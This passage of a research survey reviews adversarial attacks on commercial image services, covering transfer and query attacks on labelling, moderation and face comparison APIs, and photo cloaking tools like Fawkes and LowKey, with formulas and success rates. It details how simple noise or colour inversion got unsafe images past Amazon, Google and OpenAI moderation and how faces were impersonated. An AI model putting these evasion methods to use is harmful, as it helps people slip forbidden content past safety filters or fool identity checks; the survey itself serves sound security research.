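The choice of algorithm mattered more than any other factor the attacker controlled. FGSM, which takes a single step along the surrogate's gradient, caused about 12 percentage points more object errors than CW2, which searches for a minimal change. This agrees with the trade-off Dong and colleagues described in the laboratory, where taking many small steps fitted the alteration too closely to the surrogate.

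Mao and colleagues count an attack as a targeted success when the service gives the altered picture the same wrong label as the surrogate, which happened for between 3% and 10% of the pictures. With most of the nine algorithms, however, the attacker took whatever wrong label the surrogate produced instead of choosing one in advance, so the result on targeted attacks is weaker than it looks.

Success did not rise steadily with surrogate depth. VGG-16 raised the success rate by 7.8 points over the shallower VGG-11, but VGG-13 and the deeper VGG-19 did no better than VGG-11. The three ResNets performed about equally on objects. A more accurate classifier was not always a better surrogate. Pretraining on ImageNet made the object surrogates more accurate but lowered non-targeted success by 1.8 points. On gender, pretraining raised success slightly.

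The most important finding by Mao and colleagues may be that the success rate correlates more strongly with the total change to a picture than with the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual budget limits only the largest change. They measured total change as the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Its correlation with the success rate was above 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for the largest change. To test whether total change was the cause, they dropped the gradient and randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by exactly 0.1, redrawing the pattern until it fooled a surrogate, up to 1,000 times.

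This noise caused errors on 39.1% of pictures on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on AWS, well above the averages for the nine algorithms. Those averages include algorithms that hardly change the picture, but even FGSM, which changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, has an estimated error rate of only about 30% on Google in the regression. At this budget, much of the apparent transfer may be sensitivity to heavy noise.

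### Newer transfer attacks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, note that this test covered only conventional attacks from before 2017. Later attacks do much better. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, build on MI-FGSM, the momentum method from the previous section. Before each step, their attack (GGS) averages the surrogate's gradients at 20 points near the current image. It places each point at a random distance in the direction of the previous point's gradient. This is meant to produce an alteration that still works if the target differs somewhat from the surrogate.

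They tested the attack on four Chinese labelling services with a budget of 16/255, which is smaller than Mao's. Unlike Mao and colleagues, they give a figure for accuracy on the unaltered pictures. The last column below gives the minimum share of originally correct answers that GGS changed to wrong ones.

| Service | Accuracy, unaltered | After MI-FGSM | After GGS | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
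| Alibaba | 81.3% | 44.8% | 15.7% | at least 81% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 25.0% | 21.7% | at least 66% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 29.7% | 10.9% | at least 78% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 24.7% | 13.9% | at least 70% |

Baidu mislabelled 89.1% of the attacked pictures, but it had already mislabelled 51.5% of them before the attack. Even excluding those earlier errors, the attack's success rate is far higher than any of Mao's averages.

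Other recent tests avoid clean errors in different ways. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports success rates of 86% on Baidu and 80% on Alibaba, using only 50 pictures, all of which the services labelled correctly before alteration. Each picture is therefore worth two percentage points. *StyLess* (2023) reports 85.2% on Google Cloud Vision, with 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50 surrogate. An attack succeeded if it changed the service's original top label. This removes clean errors, but it would count a change from "Sports" to "Baseball" as a success, which Mao's rule would not.

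*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tests attacks with 60 pictures on Baidu's service, which recognizes over 100,000 categories. It uses two rules to judge whether an attack succeeded. The looser rule requires the top label to be wrong, and the stricter one requires the correct label to drop out of the top five. The paper's own attack beat the alternatives by at least 5 points under both rules. The stricter rule is closer to Mao's, but it is based on the label's rank, while Mao's is based on confidence.

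### Attacks that query the service

The best-known query attack on a cloud image service was targeted. Ilyas and colleagues tried to make Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers "dog". Google returned no score for "dog" on the original picture, so the attackers had no score to raise. They instead started with a photograph of a dog and gradually altered it to look like the photograph of the skiers. At each stage they kept "dog" in the returned list and used gradient estimation to raise its score.

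The final picture looked like the skiers, differed from the original by at most 0.1 per pixel value, and received the label "Dog" with a score of 91%. The nine labels that the researchers show still included "Snow" and "Winter", but none for skiing. This shows that the attack can work on a commercial service, but the result is for a single picture, with no success rate or query count. On the researchers' laboratory network, the same method succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries and half the allowed pixel change. At the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Google charged in 2019, that many queries would cost about $74. A non-targeted attack would probably need fewer queries.

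In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) ran non-targeted query attacks on services that flag pornography, violence or politicians. They collected 100 pictures of each kind and attacked only those that a service flagged correctly. One attack changes a few pixels at a time and keeps the changes that lower the service's score most. The other paints over the person in the picture, then restores as much as it can while the service still classifies the picture as normal. Both use image segmentation to find which pixels belong to the person, so that they don't waste queries on the background.

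Against pornography detectors, the first attack succeeded on 54% of pictures at Azure, 34% at Baidu and 19% at Alibaba. The second succeeded on 80% at Azure, 46% at Baidu, 36% at Alibaba and 78% at Google. No successful attack needed more than 3,000 queries, and the researchers stayed within the services' free allowances. The success rates are well below the near-total success of score-based attacks in the laboratory, but the limits on altering the pictures differ too much for an exact comparison. Some samples are also very small, such as the 32 pictures flagged by Baidu's violence detector, on which the first attack had 100% success.

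### Noise, greyscale and colour inversion

Simple image processing did better than either of these attacks. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) had already shown that an average of 14.25% impulse noise, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was enough to mislead Google's service. A noise filter mostly restored the original answers. Li and colleagues tried this noise and four other changes, and reported a success rate of about 100% for image processing on all five platforms.

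That figure comes from raising the strength of the noise until the service misclassified the picture, so the attack has no fixed noise budget, and the attacker has to check the service's answer at each strength. Changes of fixed strength had mixed results. Binarization, which reduces a picture to black and white dots, succeeded at least 88% of the time on every service, but it makes the content much harder to see. Turning pornographic pictures grey does far less damage, but it fooled Azure only 22% of the time, AWS 11%, Google 4%, and Baidu and Alibaba never.

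Filtering was also a less reliable defence than the 2017 result suggested. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut the success rate of salt-and-pepper noise on pornographic images from 100% to 8% on AWS and 7% on Alibaba, but the rate stayed at 90% or more on Azure, Baidu and Google.

In a test from July 2026, described in *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues applied seven simple changes to 1,000 pornographic pictures and sent them to the image moderation services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI. They counted an attack as successful only if the service flagged the original picture but passed the altered one. Amazon flagged 962 of the originals, Google 985 and OpenAI 912.

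For changes of adjustable strength, the researchers measured how similar each altered picture was to the original, with 1 meaning identical. The last row of the table uses the strongest noise that kept each picture's similarity at 0.6 or more.

| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Colours inverted | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
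| Salt-and-pepper noise, similarity at least 0.6 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

The attacker here needs no surrogate model and no knowledge of the service. The alterations are far larger than laboratory perturbation limits would allow, but that matters little to someone who wants to post a forbidden picture, as long as viewers can still recognize it. The researchers counted a picture as flagged if Amazon returned any moderation label, which makes Amazon's rate for inverted colours even more striking.

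The similarity limit, which restricts how much the noise may damage a picture, accounts for most of the gap between this study's 30% success rate and the 100% reported in 2019. When Alecci and colleagues dropped the limit but kept the same pictures, service and type of noise, 99.6% of the pictures got past OpenAI's service at one or more of the noise strengths they tried.

Greyscale has no strength setting, so it allows a fairer comparison over time. Google's rate on pornography fell from 4% in 2019 to 1.1% in 2026, and Amazon's from 11% to 1.8%. The services may have improved, although the earlier rates are based on only 90 and 84 pictures from a different collection.

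OpenAI's service was easier to evade with other material. When the colours were inverted, it missed 34.7% of the sexual, violent and self-harm pictures it had flagged in UnsafeBench, a public benchmark for image safety. That was four times the rate on the pornography set. Averaged over all seven changes, it missed self-harm pictures most often.

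## Attacks on commercial face comparison services

Researchers have attacked commercial face comparison services both by querying them and by transferring image alterations computed on surrogate models. In the query attacks in this section, the goal was to impersonate someone or to hide a face from the detector, so the dodging rates come from two transfer studies.

### An evolutionary search with yes-or-no answers

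Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, introduced what they believe was the first label-only attack on face recognition. (Its first author also led the work on the momentum method for transfer attacks.) The attacker sees only the decision and may change any pixel, but wants the result to look as much like the original photograph x as possible. The search therefore minimizes

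L(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖ if the system gives the wrong answer sought, and L(x′) = ∞ otherwise.

It works as follows:

1. Start from an image that already gets the wrong answer. For dodging this is random noise, and for impersonation it is a photograph of the person to be impersonated.
2. Draw a random change z with 45 × 45 × 3 = 6,075 values, although the face image itself has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632. Each value has its own variance, which the search adjusts as it goes.
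3. Keep one value in twenty and set the rest to zero. Values with a larger variance are more likely to stay.
4. Enlarge z to the size of the image by interpolation, and add a small step towards the original, μ(x − x′).
5. Submit the new image. Accept it if the answer is still wrong and the image is closer to the original than before. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

The search needs the step towards the original because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the line back to the original, so a purely random change hardly ever brings the image closer. Dong and colleagues prove that without this step, the chance of an accepted change would shrink with the square of the number of dimensions. The search adjusts μ, which controls the size of the step, by multiplying it by exp(P − 1/5), where P is the share of recent changes that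 it accepted. If it accepts more than one in five, it takes larger steps towards the original, and if fewer, smaller ones.

The variances form the diagonal of a covariance matrix C, and the search updates them after each accepted change:

p ← (1 − a)p + √(a(2 − a)) · z/σ

cᵢᵢ ← (1 − b)cᵢᵢ + b · pᵢ²

Here p is a running record of the accepted changes that gives older changes gradually less weight. The overall size of the random changes is σ, and a and b are small constants (0.01 and 0.001). Where accepted changes have repeatedly moved a value in the same direction, pᵢ and the variance grow, so the search makes larger changes there. A full covariance matrix would also record how accepted changes to different values are correlated, but with 6,075 values it would have about 37 million entries.

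The learned variances mattered less than the smaller search space. In dodging attacks on ArcFace, a public recognition network, a version with neither feature ended with a typical change of 5.2 brightness steps (out of 255) per pixel value after 10,000 queries. Learning the variances reduced this to 5.0, and using them to choose which values to change reduced it to 4.1. Searching in the smaller space reduced it to 1.8.

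### How the distortion falls with more queries

As with the Boundary Attack, the relevant measure is how much the final image differs from the original, not the success rate. For each goal, Dong and colleagues used 500 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of press photographs. The tested networks had judged all of these pairs correctly. Dong and colleagues report the mean squared error, which the table converts to a typical change per pixel value, in brightness steps. The table's figures are for ArcFace deciding whether two photographs match.

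| Queries | Evolutionary, dodging | Evolutionary, impersonation | Boundary Attack, dodging | Boundary Attack, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 39.5 | 36.1 |
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The evolutionary attack's advantage is greatest at a few thousand queries and nearly disappears at 100,000. In the example shown, 2,000 queries were enough to produce a change people could hardly see.

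Impersonation needed slightly smaller changes than dodging here, although it is supposedly the harder goal. When the network instead had to name the person from a gallery of 500 people, dodging needed a typical change of 1.9 steps after 10,000 queries, and impersonation needed 2.4. In the gallery test, a dodging image succeeds if any of 499 other people is the closest match, while an impersonation image has to be closest to one particular person. Dodging doesn't have this advantage in a yes-or-no comparison, which has only one possible wrong answer.

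### The test on Tencent's service

Dong and colleagues then attacked the face comparison service on Tencent's AI Open Platform. Three of the seven researchers worked at Tencent. The service returned a similarity score, but the attack used only whether the score was above 90, a threshold the researchers chose themselves. They tested only impersonation, on ten pairs of photographs, with at most 10,000 queries per pair.

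The evolutionary attack ended with a typical change of about 13 brightness steps, compared with 33 for both the Boundary Attack and another label-only method. A fourth method, which estimates scores from labels, found no successful image within the query limit. In the laboratory, impersonation needed only 1.0 to 1.6 steps after the same number of queries, depending on the network. The researchers don't explain why the commercial service required so much larger a change. The service's front end may have weakened the changes, and the threshold of 90 may have been unusually strict, making impersonation harder.

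The test therefore provides no dodging rate for Tencent. The dodging attack also starts from random noise, in which a face detector would probably find no face, so a real service might return an error instead of "different people". This problem doesn't occur in the laboratory.

The attack also requires submitting exact pixel values thousands of times. A developer with an account can do this, but gains nothing from fooling their own comparison. The closest real use is probably an online identity check that accepts an uploaded photograph, though few such checks would allow thousands of attempts. An altered picture that still looked like the applicant could fool both the software and a human reviewer, whereas uploading the victim's photograph would not.

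### QEBA on Face++ and Azure

Li, Xu and colleagues, in *QEBA*, attacked two more services with an improved version of HopSkipJump, the label-only attack that estimates a direction from many slightly altered copies of an image. Like the evolutionary attack, QEBA draws its random changes from a smaller space. With B queries, the expected cosine similarity between the estimated and the true direction is roughly proportional to

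ρ · √(B / n)

where n is the number of dimensions searched and ρ is the share of the true gradient's length that lies within the smaller space. QEBA searches a sixteenth of the dimensions. If half of the gradient's length remains (ρ = 0.5), the estimate is about 0.5 × √16 = 2 times as well aligned as a search of the full space with the same number of queries. The three versions of QEBA use enlarged low-resolution noise, smooth low-frequency patterns, or directions that are common in the gradients of five public image classifiers.

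The attack on Face++ queried the "compare" function, and the researchers counted any confidence above 50% as a match. The goal was again impersonation, so they started from a photograph of a man and gradually moved it towards a photograph of a woman while Face++ continued to match it to the man. After 6,147 queries, the low-frequency version differed from the woman's photograph by a typical 13 brightness steps, about the same as in the Tencent test. The other two versions differed by 23 and 28 steps. The original HopSkipJump differed by 31 and left a second pair of eyes visible on the face.

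On Microsoft's Azure, comparing two photographs took a call to "detect", which found the faces, and a call to "verify", which compared them. Li and colleagues attacked only "detect". They made a photograph of a cat increasingly similar to the same photograph of the woman, while Azure continued to report that the altered image contained no face. After 6,352 queries, the best version differed from her photograph by about 13 steps. The result would count as dodging for a photo search engine, but it is not evidence about Azure's face comparison.

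Each experiment used a single pair of images, so neither gives a success rate. Image files store brightness only in whole steps, a practical problem that these experiments address but laboratory tests often ignore. When a search tries very small changes, part of each change is lost when the file is saved, which leads to wrong conclusions from the service's answer. QEBA rounds each image before sending it and uses the rounded change in its calculations.

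Li and colleagues justify using only yes-or-no answers on the grounds that people who log in to a phone through Face++ learn only whether they got in. But a phone takes the picture with its own camera, so an attacker can't choose the pixels. The attacker in the experiment can upload images directly, as a developer can, while getting only the feedback a phone user would get.

### A transfer attack without queries

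In *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2018) studied an attacker who gets no answers from the target. Their example is a cash machine that alerts the card holder after one failed face check. The attacker knows the general type of network the target uses, can collect millions of public photographs, and has many pictures of the person who wants to avoid recognition. Renting enough computing power to train the surrogate models would have cost about $10,000.

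In laboratory tests, attacks succeeded more often when the surrogates had more training data. With four surrogates each trained on 1.9 million photographs, as many as the target, dodging succeeded 98.8% of the time and impersonation 25.2%. With 600,000 photographs per surrogate, the rates were 81.3% and 17.5%, and with 60,000 they were 34.5% and 7.1%. The type of network made much less difference to dodging, which succeeded at least 93% of the time across three types. Tong and colleagues found that knowing the target's architecture helps more than knowing its training data, which seems to contradict these results. However, they compared surrogates trained on the target's own data with surrogates trained on other data, while Tang and colleagues varied the amount of data. The people in Tang's tests also appeared in the training data of both the surrogates and the target, which probably raised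 the success rates.

An attacker can't match a company's data but can make the surrogates better at recognizing one person. Tang and colleagues noticed that in well-trained networks, blending two faces changes the embedding at a nearly constant rate. If a picture is 70% photograph A and 30% photograph B, its cosine distance from A (1 minus the cosine similarity) is close to 0.3. They blended the dodger's photographs with those of other people and trained the surrogates further to follow this rule, by minimizing

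(d_A − λ)² + (d_B − (1 − λ))²

where λ is the share of B in the blend, and d_A and d_B are its distances from the two photographs. A second term in the training objective kept the network from losing what it had already learned.

The researchers tested the resulting images on three services with free online demonstrations and on a commercial product from SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company. They obtained the product, which was not open to the public, through a collaboration. SenseTime had trained its model on more than 20 million photographs of a million people. The researchers used 100 photographs for dodging and 100 pairs for impersonation.

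| System | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| ColorReco | 98% | 74% |
| FaceVisa | 96% | 85% |
| Face++ | 95% | 69% |
| SenseTime | 89% | 62% |
| SenseTime, without the extra training | 70% | 11% |

Several scoring rules made success harder. The dodging test compared each altered photograph with its original, so the similarity started at its maximum. A system searching for someone would normally hold a different photograph, with a lower initial similarity. On the online services, a picture in which the system found no face counted as a failure. The two goals also had separate thresholds. On Face++, dodging required a score below 0.623 and impersonation required one above 0.691, so a score of 0.65 met neither goal.

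The attack had no fixed perturbation budget. The search allowed larger and larger changes until the altered image fooled the surrogates, so the 89% rate is not comparable with one measured at a fixed budget such as ε = 8/255. The 100 dodging photographs for the online services showed only ten people, so these rates are less certain than they would be with 100 different people.

Uploading a file closely matches one real situation, in which someone posts an altered photograph online and hopes a face search won't connect it to them. That person controls every pixel and gets no feedback. Uploading is a poor match for the cash machine, which takes its own picture. Tang and colleagues found images that worked with changes only around the eyes, which might be printed on glasses, but they tested the commercial systems with files.

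### RobFR's test of Microsoft and Tencent

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) used a conventional transfer attack in *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks on face recognition. The attack involved no extra training for particular people. They computed alterations on four public networks (ArcFace, CosFace, FaceNet and SphereFace) and sent the altered images to services from Microsoft and Tencent. In their black-box tests, they changed each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps.

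The attack extends the momentum method by covering four squares of the face, each 7 pixels wide, before computing each step. The squares are placed at randomly chosen landmarks, such as the eyes and nose. Different face networks rely on different parts of the face, so an alteration that targets the areas important to one network may fail on another. Covering some landmarks makes the surrogate use the rest of the face, which spreads the alteration more widely.

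On Microsoft's service, dodging attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time and impersonation attacks 65.0%. The service classified 98.8% of unaltered LFW pairs correctly, so its ordinary errors can explain very little of the dodging rate. Tencent's service was more resistant, but Yang and colleagues still considered it too vulnerable for security-critical use.

For comparison, Tong and colleagues used the same limit of 8 steps in a dodging test where the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training data. Their attack succeeded on 26% of photographs against the public network VGGFace and 55% against FaceNet. The attacks and thresholds differ, but there is no sign that being commercial made a model harder to dodge.

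RobFR set its own threshold for each service, choosing the value that best separated matching from non-matching pairs in LFW. This gave 0.326 for Microsoft, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 51.23 for Tencent. Customers who worry about false matches would set a higher threshold, which would raise the dodging rate. Dong's threshold for Tencent was 90. The two tests used different Tencent platforms, so their scores may not be comparable, but if they are, dodging would be easier at Dong's threshold than the RobFR result suggests.

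The attacker in RobFR sees the two photographs to be compared but no answers from the service. This is like altering a picture before uploading it to a site that will compare it with a known photograph. However, the researchers detected, aligned and cropped the faces to 112 by 112 pixels before computing the alteration, whereas an ordinary user uploads a whole photograph, which the service crops in its own way.

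None of these tests shows that a person could dodge face recognition in front of a camera. Tong's team tested patterned glasses, which dodged VGGFace 79% of the time and FaceNet 54%, but the researchers drew the glasses onto the image files. Real glasses would also have to work despite the effects of printing, lighting and movement, so these rates are best read as upper limits.

### Why dodging was easier

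The usual explanation for why dodging is easier than impersonation is that it can succeed in more ways. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) counts every failed match as dodging, so the altered embedding can land anywhere outside the region close to the person's stored photograph. Impersonation requires it to land inside the small region around someone else's photograph.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the order was often reversed when attackers had full access to the networks. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest change that worked on 15 public networks, and impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging on 14 of them. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in label-only attacks on pairs of photographs.

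A likely reason is the position of the threshold. Yang and colleagues calculated an LFW threshold for ArcFace that corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.28. Suppose two photographs of the same person have a similarity of 0.70 and photographs of two strangers have a similarity of 0.05. Dodging then has to lower the similarity by 0.42, while impersonation has to raise it by only 0.23. An attacker who can compute the best direction, or find it through thousands of queries, benefits from the smaller change that impersonation requires.

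A transfer attacker uses surrogate networks to guess which direction an alteration will move the target's embedding, and the actual direction may be somewhat different. This often doesn't matter for dodging, because most directions lead away from the stored photograph. Impersonation requires moving the embedding towards one particular person, so even a moderate disagreement between the networks can make it fail. Tang's results fit this explanation. Extra training that made the surrogates more like a well-trained target raised impersonation success on SenseTime from 11% to 62%, but dodging success only from 70% to 89%.

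So the finding that dodging is easier applies to transfer attacks and may not hold for query attacks on pairs of photographs. Some researchers build the assumption into their tests. *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (2022), for example, allows changes of 16/255 for impersonation but only 8/255 for dodging, so comparing its rates for the two goals doesn't show which is harder. Dodging's advantage was also much larger on SenseTime (59 percentage points without the extra training) than on Microsoft's service (12 points), where the low threshold favoured impersonation.

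### How results age

Most of these tests are from 2018 to 2020, and the companies may have replaced the models since. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) provide a rare direct comparison in *Breaking High Confidence*, where they re-implemented an earlier impersonation attack on AWS Rekognition and ran it on a newer version of the service. The attacker submits 100 faces and uses the similarity score returned for each to construct a new face that should match the victim's. There is no perturbation budget, because the attacker creates the picture from scratch. The table shows success rates on three public face collections.

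| Collection | Threshold 80: original → re-run | Threshold 90: original → re-run |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | 27.0% → 21.1% | 13.9% → 9.3% |
| CFP-FP | 20.6% → 14.9% | 9.5% → 6.5% |
| AgeDB | 29.6% → 15.5% | 17.7% → 6.6% |

The attack's success rate fell by between a fifth and nearly two-thirds of its original value. Kim and colleagues tested it on version 7 of Amazon's face model in March 2026, and they think the original study, which had a deadline in August 2023, probably used version 6. They only guess that the new version caused the drop, and differences in their re-implementation could also have contributed. But their own improved attack succeeded on 99.9% of LFW faces on version 7 at a threshold of 80, again with 100 queries, so the old attack's lower rates don't mean that the service had become hard to attack.

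Kim and colleagues submitted image files directly to the service. They note that printing a face or showing it to a camera could distort it or trigger checks for fake faces. Their figures cannot show how much the dodging rates of 2018 and 2020 have changed.

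## Photo cloaking tools tested on Azure, Rekognition and Face++

A cloaking tool alters people's photos before they post them, so that a company that collects the photos can't use them to recognize those people. The usual terms are reversed here, because the "attacker" is the person whose privacy is at stake and the "target" is the system that tracks them.

Such attackers get no feedback, and they don't know which company will collect the picture or which model it will use. *Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao et al., 2021) gives two reasons for not querying a recognition service first. Thousands of queries cost money and run into rate limits, and a query attack sometimes starts by sending the service the unaltered face, which the person wants to keep from it. The person also can't correct a photograph once somebody has copied it. Cloaking tools therefore rely on transfer attacks that have to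 work at the first attempt, and the result has to look good enough for people to be willing to post it.

### Which photographs the user alters

Face recognition compares a new photograph (the probe) with stored ones (the gallery). Three tools that researchers have tested on commercial services differ in which of these they alter.

| Tool | Photographs the user alters | Photographs that stay unaltered |
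|---|---|---|
| Face-Off | New uploads that a social network wants to tag | Pictures of the user that the network already has |
| LowKey | Posted pictures that end up in a search gallery | New pictures of the user, for example from a surveillance camera |
| Fawkes | Posted pictures on which a company trains a model | New pictures of the user, as with LowKey |

If a service only compares embeddings, it makes no difference which photograph in a pair is altered, because cosine similarity is symmetric. However, a failed alteration with Face-Off exposes only that upload, while a single unaltered gallery picture may be enough to identify a LowKey or Fawkes user in every later photograph.

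Fawkes also assumes that the company trains on the pictures it collects, so altering them corrupts the model's training data, which is called data poisoning. Microsoft's Azure has a training step for uploaded faces, but Amazon's Rekognition apparently just compares each new face with the stored ones.

### Face-Off

Chandrasekaran and colleagues start from a surrogate network f and several other photographs of the user, a₁ to aₖ. The non-targeted version of their attack looks for the change δ that moves the new photograph x as far as possible from all of them on average:

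maximize (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖f(x + δ) − f(aⱼ)‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In tests, this worked better than moving away from the average of the user's embeddings. A targeted version instead moves the photograph towards pictures of a specific other person.

The tool then multiplies the finished change δ by a constant α and posts x + α·δ. At α = 2, a pixel that differed from its original value by 3 brightness steps now differs by 6. This amplification takes almost no computing time, and in laboratory tests it improved transfer more than requiring a wider safety margin on the surrogate. It also makes the change easier to see.

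In August 2018, the researchers altered photographs of the actor Matt Damon and sent them to Azure, Rekognition and Face++. They computed the changes as an impersonation attack with Leonardo DiCaprio as the target, but measured dodging by checking whether each service still matched the altered photographs to Damon. Rekognition stopped matching them at a total change of about 4.5, Azure at about 6 and Face++ at about 12. The threshold for Rekognition was 50 out of 100, and a smaller change would have been enough at the 80 or 95 that AWS gives as examples.

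Two years later, the researchers submitted the same pictures again. The alterations still worked on all three services, to varying degrees, and the researchers concluded that the companies had not added defences. A test on one pair of actors is weak evidence for a claim about three companies, but few other tests show how well cloaked photos keep working on real services over time.

A larger test used 30 pairings of six celebrities and measured how often the right person was among a service's three best matches. The table shows the results for one of the two attack algorithms, with no extra safety margin.

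| Amplification α | Face++ | Azure | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| 3.4 | 78% | 34% | 75% |
| 5.0 | 54% | 16% | 55% |
| 8.2 | 22% | 6% | 35% |

Two user studies with 423 participants in total tested how much alteration people accept. In the first, 167 people rated altered portraits and 163 rated altered pictures in which the face was only a small part of the scene, all with amplification α between 1.4 and 2.4. About 40% were willing to upload at least one of the portraits, and most were willing to upload the scenes except at the strongest amplification. In the second study, 93 people submitted their own photographs and received altered versions. Nearly all those who cared strongly about privacy were willing to post the altered versions at any amplification.

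Many of the alterations people found acceptable seem to have been too weak to keep them off a short list of candidates. In the table, the services still listed the right person among their top three at least 78% of the time at α = 1.8, which is in the middle of the range that the first study tested. The two experiments used different surrogates, though, so a given α may not mean quite the same thing in both. For some people, including members of minorities, even strong amplification did not transfer to the services. The researchers suspect bias in the training data of both the surrogates and the commercial models.

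### LowKey

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, built the front end into the attack. Their program alters the whole photograph, but at every step it runs the picture through a typical front end before computing the embedding, so it favours changes that survive this processing. It looks for the altered photograph x′ that maximizes

(1/2n) · Σᵢ [Dᵢ(x, x′) + Dᵢ(x, G(x′))] − λ · LPIPS(x, x′)

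Here Dᵢ is the distance between surrogate network i's representations of the two faces after the front end has processed them, and n is the number of surrogates. G blurs the picture slightly. LPIPS, a standard measure of how different two images look to people, replaces a fixed perturbation budget, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for visible changes.

The blurred term forces the attack to use smooth changes. In laboratory tests, a recognition system could undo the alterations by blurring its input only if the attack had been computed without this term. Using several surrogates also helped. When Cherepanova and colleagues computed the alteration on a single network, a different network still placed the right person among its 50 best matches for up to 53% of probes. With four surrogates, the figure was between 2.4% and 4.2% on the four test networks that were not surrogates.

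For the commercial test, the researchers used FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 public figures. They altered every gallery picture of 100 of these people, then searched for each of the 100 with an unaltered picture. On Rekognition, the gallery also contained a million pictures of strangers. The researchers ran the same test with Fawkes at its highest protection setting. The table shows how often the service found the right person, so low numbers mean good protection.

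| Search | Unaltered gallery | Gallery altered with Fawkes | Gallery altered with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Rekognition, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Azure, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Errors on unaltered photos explain little of this, since Rekognition identified more than nine in ten people in them. The top-50 search is more realistic for police, who often work from a list of suspects. Fawkes gave almost no protection in that search, because the right person was usually still among the top 50 matches.

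However, two features of the test favour the user. First, a protected photograph reaches the top 50 only if it resembles the probe more than all but about one in 20,000 of the strangers' pictures. This works like a very strict match threshold, which makes dodging easier. Second, the gallery held no clean pictures of the protected people, which is hard to achieve for anyone whose friends, employer or local newspaper also post photographs of them.

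### Fawkes

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, wanted a model that trains on someone's photographs to learn the wrong face. For each picture x, their program chooses a picture x_T of a person whose embedding lies far from the user's and then solves

minimize Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

where Φ is the surrogate and ρ limits the visible change. The chosen person serves only as a landmark and need not appear in the company's model. The attack succeeds if the model gives the user's later, unaltered photographs any wrong name, so the goal is non-targeted although the computation aims at one particular person.

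For the commercial test, the researchers took 82 photographs of a member of their team, uploaded 50 and tested with the other 32. They compared a cloak computed on an ordinary surrogate with one computed on an adversarially trained surrogate. The table gives the share of test photographs that the service failed to identify.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
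|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Results on Face++ depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Defended surrogates worked better there, although they were usually the worse choice against ordinary targets in the large laboratory study of transfer attacks described earlier.

These perfect scores are hard to reconcile with the LowKey test, in which Azure still recognized 74.2% of probes of people using Fawkes. Cherepanova and colleagues object that the original test used a gallery of only 50 images. But a small gallery doesn't necessarily make a cloak look more effective, because it contains fewer strangers who could outrank the right person. Shan and colleagues found that their own protection fell to 68% when the model had only two people to choose from. The more serious weakness is that all 82 photographs show one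 person, so the test doesn't measure how well the tool works for anyone else.

The software version may also matter. Cherepanova and colleagues published in January 2021, three months before a major update to Fawkes. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) later tested the original release on seven face networks. That release substantially raised the error rate of only one network, the one Fawkes used as its surrogate.

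Even a cloak that works protects a user less if the model also trains on uncloaked photographs of them. In a laboratory test by Shan and colleagues, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's training pictures were uncloaked. They propose that users open a second account under another name and fill it with pictures whose embeddings are close to those of the user's real face. A model that trains on both accounts may then label the user's uncloaked photographs with the second name. With the second account, protection stayed above 80% even when half of the user's pictures were uncloaked. For this experiment, the researchers assumed that the user knew which network the company used.

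### A posted photograph cannot change, but recognition can

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that no photo cloaking tool can give lasting protection. They describe cloaking as a game in which, each round, the user posts altered photos, and the company copies them and decides how to train its model. The company may also use photos from any earlier round. Because the user commits first, the alterations must defeat every model the company might use for as long as the user's face stays recognizable, which may be a decade or more. The company needs only one model that resists the old alterations. If users then switch to a stronger cloak, the company can ignore their new photos and keep using the old ones.

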